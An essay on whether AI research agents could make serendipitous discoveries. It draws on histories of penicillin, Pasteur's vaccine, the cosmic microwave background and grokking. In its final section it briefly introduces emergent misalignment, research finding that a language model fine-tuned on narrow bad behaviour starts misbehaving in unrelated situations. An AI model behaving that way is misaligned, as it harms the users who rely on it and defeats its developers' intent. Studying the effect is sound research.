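# Whether automated AI research could reproduce serendipitous scientific discovery

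## What serendipitous discovery is, and why forecasts of automated research raise the question

A serendipitous discovery is a valuable finding that researchers did not plan or expect, but whose worth someone recognised. Penicillin is the best-known example. Sociologists and historians of science have collected such cases since the 1940s, and scientists have long cited them in arguments over how far governments should steer research towards set goals. AI systems now carry out stretches of research with little human direction, and some forecasters expect them to take over research on AI itself and speed it up sharply. If a good part of past progress began with results that nobody was looking for, it matters whether AI systems can also find such results and make use of them.

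### Daguerre's mercury

The invention of photography is one example. In the 1830s the French painter Louis Daguerre was trying to record camera images on silvered plates treated with iodine vapour to make them sensitive to light. In the popular version, as Florida State University tells it, he put a treated plate away in a cabinet of chemicals and later found a clear image on it. By a process of elimination, he traced the effect to mercury vapour from a broken thermometer. The discovery cut exposure times from several hours to about twenty minutes.

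The story can be divided into five steps, as can other discoveries. The first was exposure to something unplanned, when the plate sat in mercury fumes. Daguerre then noticed the result, interpreted it by working out which chemical was responsible, and followed it up until he had a reliable procedure. The last step was uptake by others. After Daguerre revealed the process in August 1839, people all over Paris were making portraits within fifteen days, according to François Gouraud, who took the method to America. A discovery can fail at any of these steps, as this one would have if Daguerre had wiped the plate clean without looking at it.

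The story of Daguerre's cupboard is probably a legend. In *The Techniques and Material Aesthetics of the Daguerreotype*, Robinson (2017) retraced the invention by making new plates with the old materials. He points out that accounts of the story differ. The chemist Justus von Liebig, writing after Daguerre's death, said the plate lay for weeks near an unnoticed basin of mercury. In a standard twentieth-century history, it lay for a few days near some spilt drops. Robinson shut an exposed plate in a 35-litre box with 5 millilitres of mercury and checked it from time to time. After several months, no image had appeared.

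Daguerre's own account, printed in a book of 1862, is less romantic. "I got there step-by-step," he told a gathering in 1839. He first tried corrosive sublimate, a mercury salt, which marked the images a little but left them coarse. Calomel, a milder mercury salt, worked better. He said his *bon génie* then led him to take the single step from there to mercury vapour. One English translation renders the phrase as good fortune, while Robinson takes it to mean Daguerre's own talent. The French can also mean a guardian spirit, so the phrase does little to show whether he credited luck or skill.

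Robinson's failed test rules out only one arrangement of plate and mercury, and he concedes that no document describes Daguerre's move from calomel to mercury. His account is still better supported. It fits what Daguerre reportedly said, and when Robinson held a plate with a visible dark image over warm mercury for an hour, the dark parts turned white, which is the effect Daguerre wanted.

Even on this account, part of the discovery was unexpected. Daguerre wrote that for years he had not known that an image existed on the plate before it became visible. Robinson thinks Daguerre probably kept shortening the exposure until the camera left no visible trace, and found that mercury still brought up a picture. If so, the surprise came during a deliberate search and did not require an accidental spill.

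### From Walpole's word to Merton's pattern

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip who kept finding out, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. One of them works out that a mule blind in the right eye has passed along the road, because something has eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse. Walpole added that finding a thing you are looking for does not count. He admitted that his own example, a link between two coats of arms in an old book, was only "almost" of this kind. *The prehistory of serendipity from Bacon to Walpole* traces Walpole's formula back to Francis Bacon. Working scientists were slow to adopt the word, and McCay-Peet and Wells say it reached them in the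 1940s or 1950s.

By then the American sociologist Robert K. Merton had given "serendipity" a technical sense. In 1948 he described a "serendipity pattern", in which a researcher observes an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that becomes the occasion for a new theory or for extending an old one. The datum is unanticipated because the study had some other purpose. It is anomalous because it conflicts with what the researcher's theory or experience predicts. It is strategic if it bears on something more general than the experiment that produced it. This last condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because many anomalies are caused by error, contamination or faulty equipment and have no wider significance. A researcher who investigates every anomaly will spend most of their time finding and fixing such faults.

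Merton also thought Walpole's rule, that a serendipitous discovery must be something the discoverer wasn't looking for, was too strict for science. If a chemist searches for a treatment for ten years and then stumbles on it in an absurd way, her discovery is surely serendipitous, even though she was looking for it. The looser definition also suits the question about AI better, because AI systems nearly always start with a target.

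The philosopher Copeland (2019) argues in *On Serendipity in Science* that people can call a discovery serendipitous only in hindsight, once its outcome has proved valuable. The psychiatrist John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this observation became the start of a discovery only when lithium turned out to calm patients with mania. Copeland also objects to singling out one magic moment, because most real cases involve several accidents, including meetings between people, spread over years. The five steps are therefore a simplification, and a single discovery may go through some of them more than once.

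Her argument implies that no test can fully score a person's or a machine's serendipity as it happens. A test can check whether the subject notices a planted anomaly, interprets it sensibly and follows it up, but the value of a real anomaly may not become clear for decades.

### Four types and four mechanisms

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, later classified the examples of serendipity he found during six months in Merton's archive. He sorted them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind, and by whether the finding solved that problem, or one that people already had, or something else. This gives four types, which he named after Merton, Walpole, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

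| | Solves the given problem, or one that already existed | Solves a different problem, or a later one |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted search** | Mertonian: vulcanised rubber | Walpolian: fermentation without cells |
| **Untargeted search** | Bushian: a pill for travel sickness | Stephanian: safety glass |

Charles Goodyear had spent a decade looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. His discovery was serendipitous in the Mertonian sense, because he found what he wanted by a route he had not planned. Eduard Buchner's 1897 discovery fits Walpole's strict sense, since he was looking for something else. He wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for use in immunisation, but found that a yeast extract with no living cells still turned sugar into alcohol, which opened the field of enzymology.

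In the Bushian example, a Dr Gay prescribed a new antihistamine for hives in 1947, and his patient mentioned in passing that the ride to his office had, for once, not made her sick. Travel sickness was a known problem, but nobody involved had been working on it. In Stephanian serendipity, the problem appears only after the discovery. In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken pieces held together because a solution of cellulose nitrate had dried to a film on the inside. When he later learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents, he had a use for what he had seen.

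The line between targeted and untargeted research is not sharp. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin during a general study of sugar, which seems untargeted, but a sugar importer had set up the programme.

Yaqub also attributes the cases to four mechanisms, all of which he thinks are necessary to some degree. One is theory, because a result can surprise only someone who expected a different one. A writer in American Scientist describes the ideal as knowing roughly what you are looking for while knowing little enough about the end point to consider alternatives. The discoverers of nuclear fission had asked a clear question, whether uranium turns into radium when irradiated, and this made the actual result stand out.

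Other discoveries depend more on the observer and on habits and instruments that have little to do with theory. After two researchers removed the pancreas from laboratory animals, their technician noticed flies gathering around the urine. The urine was full of sugar, a clue linking the pancreas to diabetes.

Error can also lead to discovery. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended experiments that are a little untidy, provided the researcher knows where the untidiness lies and can trace a surprise back to it. Many scientists had carefully measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, but always under the same lighting, so they could not see that daylight changes the survival rate. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco found this effect because they were sloppier and sometimes left their plates near the window.

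The fourth mechanism is the network of people around the discoverer. Peter Agre was trying to isolate a blood-group protein when a second protein kept appearing in his tests. At first it seemed to be a contaminant. Agre then visited his former haematology professor, who suggested that it might be a channel through the cell membrane, and Agre went on to establish that it was.

In the five steps, error mostly supplies the exposure, theory and trained observation make the noticing possible, and other people help with interpretation and uptake. An AI system could be strong at some of these steps and very weak at others.

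Yaqub's scheme describes well what can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. He required only that each of his 118 examples, including Daguerre's spilt mercury, be plausible, and he later dropped eight. Merton had suspected many of the anecdotes and wrote reminders to check them, mostly without success. Yaqub also ran a quick statistical test of whether certain mechanisms go with certain types and found no link (p = 0.28), but because the stories were unverified, the test could hardly have shown much either way.

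### Posed problems, unposed problems and AI research agents

The four types rest on a simpler distinction between posed and unposed problems. A posed problem is a question that someone states before the work begins and whose answer people would recognise. An unposed problem is one that people discover through the work. Goodyear worked on a posed problem throughout. Bénédictus had no problem in mind when he dropped the flask, so his discovery is the pure case of what Stephan calls "finding answers to questions not yet posed". The case of Dr Gay's patient falls in between, because travel sickness was well known but the question of whether this drug might prevent it arose only from her remark.

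Much of the scientific work people now give AI involves problems that are already defined. *Can AI Scientists Discover Better Drugs?*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system that designed an antibiotic four times as potent as the best human-designed candidate against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The system did much of the work itself, including formulating the objective it optimised. But the bacterium was a known target and laboratories could measure potency, so it was clear in advance what would count as success.

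An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans and runs research steps, such as reading, coding, experimenting and writing, with little human direction. A person typically starts a run by giving the agent a goal in words, some tools and a budget of time or computing power. The model proposes a hypothesis and writes the code or protocol for a test. Software carries out the test and returns the result as text or numbers, which the model reads before choosing what to try next. Eventually, it writes a report. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by Rowstron and Chadha of the British research funder ARIA, describes the same loop in systems connected to an autonomous laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out.

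Two features of this loop matter for serendipity. The first is that the agent learns about the world only through what each test returns, and somebody decided beforehand what that would include, so there may be no equivalent of the flies. The second is who chooses the question. The State of AI Report uses this to distinguish an AI "co-scientist" from an AI scientist. With a co-scientist, a human still selects the question and judges the evidence, whereas an AI scientist would make those decisions itself. Google's Co-Scientist is human-led. When *Nature* published papers on it and a rival system in May 2026, Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described most of the hypotheses involved as straightforward predictions that a particular drug would work for a particular condition.

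### The take-off argument and the worry about it

Take-off is a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research. The case for expecting it is that AI research consists largely of reading, writing code, running experiments on computers and deciding what to run next, and AI systems are getting better at all of these. Once they can do most of the work, a company that used to depend on scarce human researchers can run many copies of an AI researcher around the clock. The copies find better algorithms and training methods, which produce more capable AI. That AI then finds the next improvements sooner. If each round of improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, progress accelerates until something runs short, such as computing power. Forecasters who have built quantitative models of this process differ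 a good deal over how strong the feedback is.

Some forecasts of automated research are based on the assumption that more researchers working faster will produce proportionately more of the same kind of result. But automated systems might excel at solving the problems they are given without making the unplanned discoveries that past progress drew on.

*What would it take for AI to discover penicillin*, an essay that came out of a 2026 conference on AI and science at the University of Chicago, illustrates how automated research could miss a serendipitous discovery. It describes a hypothetical autonomous laboratory that inserts engineered DNA into bacteria and repeatedly adjusts the design to maximise the yield of some chemical. One design codes for a powerful new antibiotic, which kills the bacteria. The measured yield is zero, so the algorithm drops the design and avoids similar ones, as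 it should if yield is all that matters. The essay attributes the missed discovery to two assumptions built into such laboratories: that there is a single number to optimise, and that the answer lies within reach of the instruments already connected. Andre Geim's isolation of graphene is a counterexample to the second assumption, because he used sticky tape, which nobody would have thought to list as equipment.

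The story is a thought experiment, and it lacks a comparison with human researchers. A human team that measured only yield would also have thrown the antibiotic away, and the essay concedes that nobody can count how many such findings human laboratories miss. A yield of zero is a weak clue by itself, since a broken incubator produces the same reading. To tell an antibiotic from an artefact, someone has to see that the bacteria died, think it odd, and spend time and money on a repeat. A machine could do that if its builders had it record the amount of living matter as well as the yield and gave it some reason to investigate. The assumption about instruments also seems weaker for AI research than for biology, since a software agent can often write a new measuring tool.

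Yaqub's mechanisms of serendipity give better grounds for concern. He warns that pursuing efficiency in research could suppress discoveries that come from error, and agents may well run cleaner and more uniform experiments than people do. A thousand copies of one agent, all controlling the lighting perfectly, would repeat the mistake of the scientists who missed the effect of daylight. The copies would also be far more alike than human researchers are, and Yaqub suspects that very homogeneous networhave fewer happy accidents.

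But a fixed goal does not by itself prevent an agent from making serendipitous discoveries. Two of Yaqub's four types arise in targeted research, and in the Mertonian type the surprise even helps to reach the target. Yaqub makes this point in reply to Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 plan for American science used serendipity to argue against tying research to specific goals. The reply also applies to people who doubt that a goal-driven machine can discover anything unexpected, because their argument is much the same as Bush's.

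Arguments about automated research and serendipity often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether AI agents can make unplanned discoveries at all. To do so, a system would have to notice a strange result, tell a promising anomaly from an artefact, and have research taste, the skill of choosing which leads are worth pursuing. Experiments can test this directly, at least for the early steps.

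Whether anyone will set agents up to make serendipitous discoveries depends on goals, budgets and measurements. The laboratory in the essay might run on a model that would recognise an antibiotic at once if someone showed it the dead bacteria. It fails because its operators asked only for yield. A company that pays for each experiment and wants a better product by a certain date has reasons to keep the goal that narrow, and a more intelligent model would not remove those reasons.

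Whether take-off needs unplanned discoveries is a separate question. Even if agents never make one, AI progress might still accelerate, provided enough of it comes from solving problems posed in advance, such as reaching the same test score with less computing power. Trying more candidates might also replace some of the luck. Paul Ehrlich's team found Salvarsan, the early drug against syphilis, on the 606th preparation, and a system that can try six hundred thousand has less need of a lucky accident. But volume helps only when there is a target to test against, as Ehrlich had. Bénédictus had no such target in 1903, so he could have broken any number of flasks without having a reason to record which ones held together.

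## Case histories of accidental discovery

Penicillin is one of the few famous accidental discoveries that scientists have tried to repeat at the bench.

### Penicillin

In the popular version of the discovery of penicillin, Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday in the summer of 1928 and left plates of *Staphylococcus* bacteria on his bench. A mould spore blew in through the window and landed on one. When he came back on 3 September, the bacteria around the mould had disappeared.

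In *The Penicillin Myth* (2025), Blake describes the problems with the usual story of Fleming's discovery. A minor one is that Fleming rarely if ever opened the window, and named it as the source of the mould only in 1945. The serious one is that penicillin should not have visibly affected the colonies on his plate. Penicillin prevents bacteria that are growing from rebuilding their cell walls, so they swell and burst. But a colony big enough to see consists mostly of mature or dead cells, which penicillin does not affect. Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown staphylococci in 1944 and saw no change. W. D. Foster got the same result in 1965 when he dropped penicillin crystals onto colonies. The mould must grow before the bacteria to produce a plate like Fleming's, but no bacteriologist would sow bacteria on a plate that already had a large mould on it.

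Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department in 1928, took up the puzzle in 1964. He suspected that the spore and the bacteria had reached the plate at about the same time, and that something had then slowed the bacteria's growth. Cold could do that, because staphylococci grow fastest at 37 °C, the temperature of an incubator, and barely grow at 12 °C, while the mould is much less sensitive to temperature. Hare put both on a plate and left it on his bench in stormy weather, at 16 to 18 °C. By the fifth day the plate looked almost exactly like Fleming's photograph. The method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Hare then looked up the weather for 1928 and found that a heatwave had ended on 27 July. Over the next nine days, while Fleming was on holiday, the maximum temperature passed 20 °C only twice, and not by much.

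On Hare's account, Fleming forgot to put the plate in the incubator. The mould was also unusual. Fleming's 1929 paper, *On the antibacterial action of cultures of a penicillium*, reports that only one of the eight *Penicillium* strains he tested made the antibacterial substance, and that this strain looked identical in culture to the mould from his plate. The mould may have come from the floor below, where C. J. La Touche, who studied moulds as a cause of asthma, kept a large collection with no hoods to contain the spores and a door onto the staircase to Fleming's laboratory.

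Ichikawa and Ishibashi (2026) arrived at the same temperature while preparing plates to show pharmacy students what Fleming saw. In *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp*, they started mould and bacteria together at 20, 22 and 25 °C, and the clear zone was largest at 20 °C. This supports Hare's point about the cold, but it is weaker evidence about a single spore, because they used a good-sized lump of mould and the zone shrank when they used less.

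Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, proposed a rival theory in 1989. He began with Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould, dated 30 October, eight weeks after the holiday. It describes a planned experiment in which Fleming grew the mould first and then sowed several kinds of bacteria beside it. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming was looking for new sources of lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme he had discovered earlier. Fleming's team had already tried tears from horses, hens and some fifty species at London Zoo, along with snail slime and flowers, and a stray mould would have been one more sample. On this theory, Fleming included staphylococci as a control because lysozyme did not harm them, but the mould unexpectedly did. The famous photograph would then show a plate he made later as an illustration.

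Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's theory and compares the luck in Hare's to winning a lottery three times. A reader who replied at Asimov Press, which published the essay, pointed out the flaw in that comparison. The cold spell is on record, so it cannot count against Hare's theory, and both theories need the right mould to turn up. Hare's theory adds only one coincidence, that Fleming forgot to use the incubator. He may have skipped incubation on purpose, because he liked to paint pictures with coloured bacteria and incubation can change the colours. The science writer Dattani (2026) read Hare's notes and letters in the archive and sides with him in *The trouble with serendipity*. However, nobody has explained the eight-week gap in Hare's account, and the surviving records probably cannot show which theory is right.

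Chance brought a rare mould to Fleming, who collected antibacterial substances, but he still had to notice its effect. Hare, who saw the plate at the time, admitted that he and his colleagues merely glanced at it and forgot about it. Fleming could interpret what he saw because he already knew from lysozyme that a natural substance could dissolve bacteria.

According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Fleming could not purify penicillin and sent the mould to anyone who asked, hoping they could. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used penicillin successfully on eye infections in newborn babies. But according to Henry (2019) in *Etymologia*, its use as a drug went largely unexplored until 1940, more than a decade after its discovery, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team treated infected mice.

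### Chicken cholera

Louis Pasteur's chicken cholera vaccine was the first vaccine made in a laboratory. According to legend, he left some cultures of the microbe standing over the summer of 1879. When he injected hens with them in the autumn, the birds fell ill but recovered. He then gave the same hens a fresh, deadly culture, which they also survived. Pasteur was silent for a minute, then cried out that the birds were vaccinated.

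Cadeddu (1985), in *Pasteur et le choléra des poules*, checked the story that Pasteur discovered the chicken cholera vaccine by accident against his laboratory notebooks, which the family had given to the French national library only in 1979. He traced the story to Émile Duclaux, Pasteur's successor at the Pasteur Institute, who published it the year after Pasteur died, and later writers repeated it. Charles Chamberland, who was working in the laboratory at the time of the discovery, had described the vaccine in 1883 without mentioning chance.

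In Pasteur's own note from March 1880, the experiment that is supposed to have revealed vaccination ends differently. While away, he had asked his assistant Émile Roux to regrow four flasks of the microbe. The new cultures were slow to start, probably because the broth had turned acid. Roux thought the microbe had stopped growing and injected two hens with a culture from July. Both survived, but when he injected them again eight days later with one of the slow cultures, they died within four days.

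The real anomaly came in December. *Tentative d'approche d'une partie du cheminement de Pasteur à l'origine de l'invention* (Trehiou, 2016) sets out Pasteur's notebook entries date by date. On 5 December, ten hens received a culture that had spent over five weeks in acid broth, and all ten lived. A week later they also survived a culture that killed hens that had not been injected before. Either the first injections had protected them or they had caught the disease before Pasteur bought them. On 20 December he found out why the first culture was weak: someone had mistakenly sown it in broth that had turned acidic while exposed to air over the holidays. He wrote "Erreur commise" (error made) in the notebook.

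Pasteur did not immediately understand what he had found. On 30 December he wrote that the idea of vaccinating with an old culture was vanishing. In January he ran the comparison that settled the question: 19 new hens died from a virulent culture, while eight hens that had already had two injections survived it. He still did not know what weakened the microbe, and it was October 1880 before he hypothesized that oxygen in the air was the cause.

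Cadeddu concludes that chance was unimportant, and Dattani writes that Roux did the key experiments deliberately. The notebooks support a weaker conclusion, because although the experiments were deliberate, Pasteur himself said the acid broth was a mistake. Cadeddu suspects that Roux had been trying acid broth on purpose without telling Pasteur, but admits that he may never be able to prove it and that Pasteur's note does not rule out chance.

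A mistake therefore accounted for at least part of the exposure. Pasteur noticed the result because he knew how quickly the microbe normally grew and killed, but interpreting it and following it up took weeks of contradictory trials. Since 1878 he had wanted to immunise animals against infectious diseases, so the discovery addressed a problem he had already posed and fits Yaqub's Mertonian type. Uptake was contentious. Pasteur kept the method secret when he announced the vaccine in February 1880, and Jules Guérin, an elderly member of the Academy of Medicine who had protested at the secrecy, challenged him to a duel that October.

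### The background radiation

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson made their accidental discovery during a very careful measurement. In 1963 they took over a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories that engineers had built for satellite communication. Wilson (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, that one of their aims was to measure the faint radio halo around our galaxy.

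Radio astronomers normally point a telescope at a source, then at empty sky beside it, and subtract one reading from the other. This removes noise from the ground, the air and the instrument, but also any signal that is the same in every direction. Penzias and Wilson wanted to measure the Milky Way's halo, which surrounds us, so they needed an absolute reading. Penzias built a reference source cooled with liquid helium to about 5 kelvin (K), and Wilson built a switch to compare it with the antenna. They started at a wavelength of 7 centimetres, where the halo should have been too faint to detect, to check that the equipment worked.

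Penzias and Wilson expected the antenna to read 3.3 K, with 2.3 K from the atmosphere and the rest from the ground and the antenna's walls. It read about 7.5 K.

Other engineers at Bell had already seen this excess. A similar receiver in 1959 ran about 3 K too hot, and E. A. Ohm had found an excess of 3.3 K in the antenna that Penzias and Wilson later inherited. Both discrepancies were smaller than the experimental error, and nobody paid them much attention. Penzias and Wilson could not ignore the excess once they had compared the antenna with their helium reference, and they had to explain it before they could go ahead with the halo experiment.

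Penzias and Wilson checked possible sources of the excess noise in their antenna. They tilted the antenna and found that the atmosphere contributed as much noise as they had assumed. They pointed it at New York City and found no unusual noise. They also ruled out the galaxy, because its radiation would have varied across the sky and the excess noise did not.

The interpretation came from a Princeton group that was trying to detect radiation left over from the big bang and expected it to be at about 3.5 K. Penzias heard of the group's unpublished paper in a casual conversation. The two teams published side by side in 1965, Penzias and Wilson under the title *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*. George Gamow had predicted such radiation two decades before its discovery. Yaqub counts the discovery as serendipity because Penzias and Wilson did not know of the prediction,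 unlike the physicists who built experiments to look for the Higgs boson.

Penzias and Wilson noticed the unexplained noise in their antenna and did most of the follow-up on their own, without luck. Chance put them in touch with researchers who could identify it as the cosmic microwave background. Those researchers were already looking for the radiation, so astronomers would probably have found it soon anyway.

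### Stomach bacteria

Gastroenterologists used to believe that bacteria could not live in the stomach, because biopsies had failed to show any. Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, kept seeing large numbers of them near damaged cells in samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Yaqub attributes this partly to Warren's profession, because pathologists examine samples systematically, whatever the current theory of the stomach. Warren struggled to interest the specialists. Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, became convinced that the bacteria mattered after he successfully treated a gastritis patient with an antibiotic.

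Marshall needed to grow the bacteria to identify and test them, but for months he could not. He thought they were *Campylobacter*, which grows in two days, so the laboratory threw away any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours. Over one Easter weekend, the laboratory accidentally left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew.

Before Easter, Warren and Marshall had already encountered the bacteria, noticed them and formed a first interpretation. The accident rescued the follow-up by leaving the cultures to incubate for longer than usual. Waiting longer had seemed pointless if the bacteria were *Campylobacter*, and because nobody did, nobody could discover that the guess about their growth was wrong. Anyone who had deliberately varied the incubation time would have found the same thing. Other scientists eventually accepted the finding, and Warren and Marshall won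 a Nobel Prize in 2005. Yaqub took the Easter story from a 2007 book of such discoveries, and nobody has scrutinised it the way Hare scrutinised the story of Fleming's plate.

### Sildenafil

Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The drug did not work well for angina, but the trials showed that it could treat erectile dysfunction, and the company redeveloped it as Viagra. Similarly, imipramine failed as a schizophrenia treatment but became an antidepressant, and minoxidil was already in use for high blood pressure when doctors found that it helped people keep and regrow their hair. Dattani expects stories like these to hold up to scrutiny because side effects are difficult to predict.

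Exposure hardly required an accident here, because a drug circulates through the whole body and can act on organs that nobody is studying. Trials also routinely ask about side effects, so researchers can notice effects unrelated to their target. Interpretation was easy, since the effect was obvious and the problem well known. But follow-up required Pfizer to give up its original goal, which was easier because the drug was failing. Uptake was quick because a large market already existed.

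### How much of it was accident?

Dattani argues more broadly that calling such discoveries accidents is sometimes the opposite of the truth. Pasteur and Roux carried out hundreds of experiments, and the popular story understates their work. She also doubts the story of how Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, because his notes were burned at his request and nobody can check it.

She also cites her friend Niko McCarty, who looked into several famous accidents in biology. He credits systematic trial and error for green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make parts of living cells glow, and for nanopore sequencing, a way of reading DNA. He describes optogenetics, the control of brain cells with light, as "engineered serendipity". Its inventors wrote down exactly what they needed, then listed every way they could think of to get it.

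Green fluorescent protein is a poor fit for this argument because its discovery involved both systematic search and accident. In 1961 Osamu Shimomura was trying to extract the substance that makes a jellyfish glow. According to Murdock, of the University of California's newsroom, his samples gave only a weak light until he poured them into a sink at the end of the day and they flashed bright blue. Calcium from seawater in the sink had set them off. But living jellyfish glow green, and that mismatch led him to green fluorescent protein. Sunil's *A Brief History of GFP*, which Dattani herself links to, calls it a chance discovery, but also describes a deliberate rethink in a rowing boat after two weeks of failure.

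McCarty's case is stronger for optogenetics, although even there one of the inventors credits luck. In 2004 Edward Boyden put a light-sensitive protein into neurons and found, on the first night, that pulses of blue light a few milliseconds long could make them fire. In *An account of the path to realizing tools for controlling brain circuits* (2013), Boyden writes that "serendipity had struck", because the natural protein was good enough without modification. But he was hoping for this result, so getting it on the first try was lucky but not a serendipitous discovery.

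The revisionists are right about the legends and right that these discoveries came mostly from search, but they go too far when they treat search and accident as alternatives. The evidence doesn't support the stories of Fleming's window and Pasteur's sudden revelation, but it does support a stray spore and a wrong flask of broth. The usual account of sildenafil is almost entirely accurate. In most of these cases, chance introduced a condition that nobody had thought to try. With the background radiation, chance supplied the interpretation, but in every case the decision to keep going came from the researchers.

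If Root-Bernstein is right that penicillin came from a broad screen with a well-chosen control, its discovery is fairly encouraging for automated research, because machines can run broad screens.

### What a machine would have needed

An automated laboratory could have faced any of these situations. The table lists what it would have had to do differently from a laboratory that simply carried out the plan.

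| Case | Record | Notice | Have permission to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penicillin** | Images of whole plates, spoiled ones included, with their temperature history | Bacteria missing or fading near a contaminant | Keep a ruined plate and grow the contaminant |
| **Chicken cholera** | The age and acidity of each broth, and every hen's past injections | Hens surviving a dose that kills new ones | Spend weeks and many hens on contradictory results |
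| **Background radiation** | The absolute signal, against a cold reference | The same small excess in every direction | Delay the planned survey and consult other groups |
| **Stomach bacteria** | Whole biopsy images, and plates after the second day | Bacteria beside damaged cells, and no growth from samples full of them | Break the 48-hour rule |
| **Sildenafil** | Whatever volunteers report, related to the heart or not | The same side effect in several people | Change what the drug is for |

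Most of the recording would require few resources. The background radiation is harder to handle, because the standard method subtracts the signal that mattered. Software that calibrated the antenna automatically might have attributed the extra few degrees to the instrument and removed them from every later reading. The earlier engineers did something similar when they treated the excess as measurement error.

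In three of the five cases, somebody left something standing for longer than planned during a holiday. Machines work through holidays, so a robot following the 48-hour rule would have thrown out Marshall's plates on time, even over Easter. But an incubator with a camera can keep plates for a week at little cost, and a program allowed to vary the incubation time could have grown the bacteria without the accident or the months of failure before it.

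Permission looks like the hardest column to fill. A contaminated plate is nearly always just a spoiled experiment. Pasteur's notebook for December 1879 would have looked to a funder like a project going wrong. Analysing the angina data could not have settled whether Pfizer should sell a different kind of drug, because that depended on what the company wanted. A laboratory told to maximise one number would fail here in the same way as the imagined one that threw away its antibiotic.

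### What the stories leave out

All these cases were recorded by people who knew how they ended. In 1944, when penicillin was already a success, Fleming described the famous plate as the original one and warned that after fifteen years it was very hard to say what he had been thinking. Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002), in *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, point out that the version children learn follows the template of a quest, with a long search and a hero whom the establishment resists.

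Scientific papers leave out accidents, whereas popular books exaggerate their number. A historian who relied on either source alone would therefore miscount them. Fleming's 1929 paper omitted which culture medium he had used and whether he had incubated the plate. Robert Koch complained in 1882 that Pasteur reported only what favoured him (Cavaillon and Legout, 2022, *Louis Pasteur*).

Survivorship bias is a deeper problem. We hear a story only if somebody completed all five steps, so a collection of these stories cannot show how often people fail at any one step. We know about a few failures only because someone else succeeded later. Bell's engineers had the 3 K excess in their figures and passed over it. Yaqub mentions an African frog whose skin contains an antimicrobial substance. Many scientists had operated on these frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed it.

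To judge whether a laboratory should pursue unexpected results, we need to know how many anomalies researchers followed up and how many of those led to discoveries. We also need to know how many promising anomalies people miss to judge whether machines would do worse. Case histories record only some of the successes. Fleming advised never neglecting an extraordinary appearance, though he thought it was usually a false alarm.

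## Accidental discoveries in machine learning

Take-off arguments are mostly about research on AI itself, so the history of machine learning bears on them more directly than the history of penicillin does. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer, rather than a person, sets the parameters by running examples through the network and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Developers often learn what a network can do only by testing it, so the results can easily surprise them. Several people who were surprised in this way have described how it happened.

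### A run left on over a holiday

One of these surprises is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on all others, and then much later starts getting the others right. A team at OpenAI was studying how a small network learns arithmetic on a clock face with 97 numbers. They trained it on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. As expected, it memorised the training sums and did badly on the others. Engineers usually stop training at this point, because continuing tends to make a network worse on new examples.

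Alethea Power, who led the team that discovered grokking, told a conference in September 2022: "And then one day, we got lucky. And by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a colleague had gone on holiday without stopping a training run. The network kept training until it suddenly became accurate on sums it had never seen, and automatic tests alerted the rest of the team. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. This account doesn't mention a holiday, but the two are compatible. The team's own paper, *Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), leaves the accident out of its main text, as scientific papers tend to.

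In the paper's main example, which uses division, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the examples it hadn't trained on. It showed hardly any improvement on those before 100,000 steps, the limit the team set for most of its other experiments. A run stopped at that usual limit would have shown almost none of the later improvement.

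Other researchers soon established that grokking was not an artefact. Neel Nanda analysed a similar network and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added them using sines and cosines. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because the general method had been forming inside the network while memorisation still produced the answers. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed how to produce grokking on images and language and how to remove it from arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. This work has taught researchers something about how networks learn general rules, but when Quanta Magazine surveyed it in 2024, the studies covered only extremely small networks, and it was unclear whether the findings would hold for large ones.

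### A question outside the experiment

Emergent misalignment is a more recent accidental discovery with more obvious practical importance. A language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in situations unrelated to the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, and Jan Betley gives a detailed account in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*.

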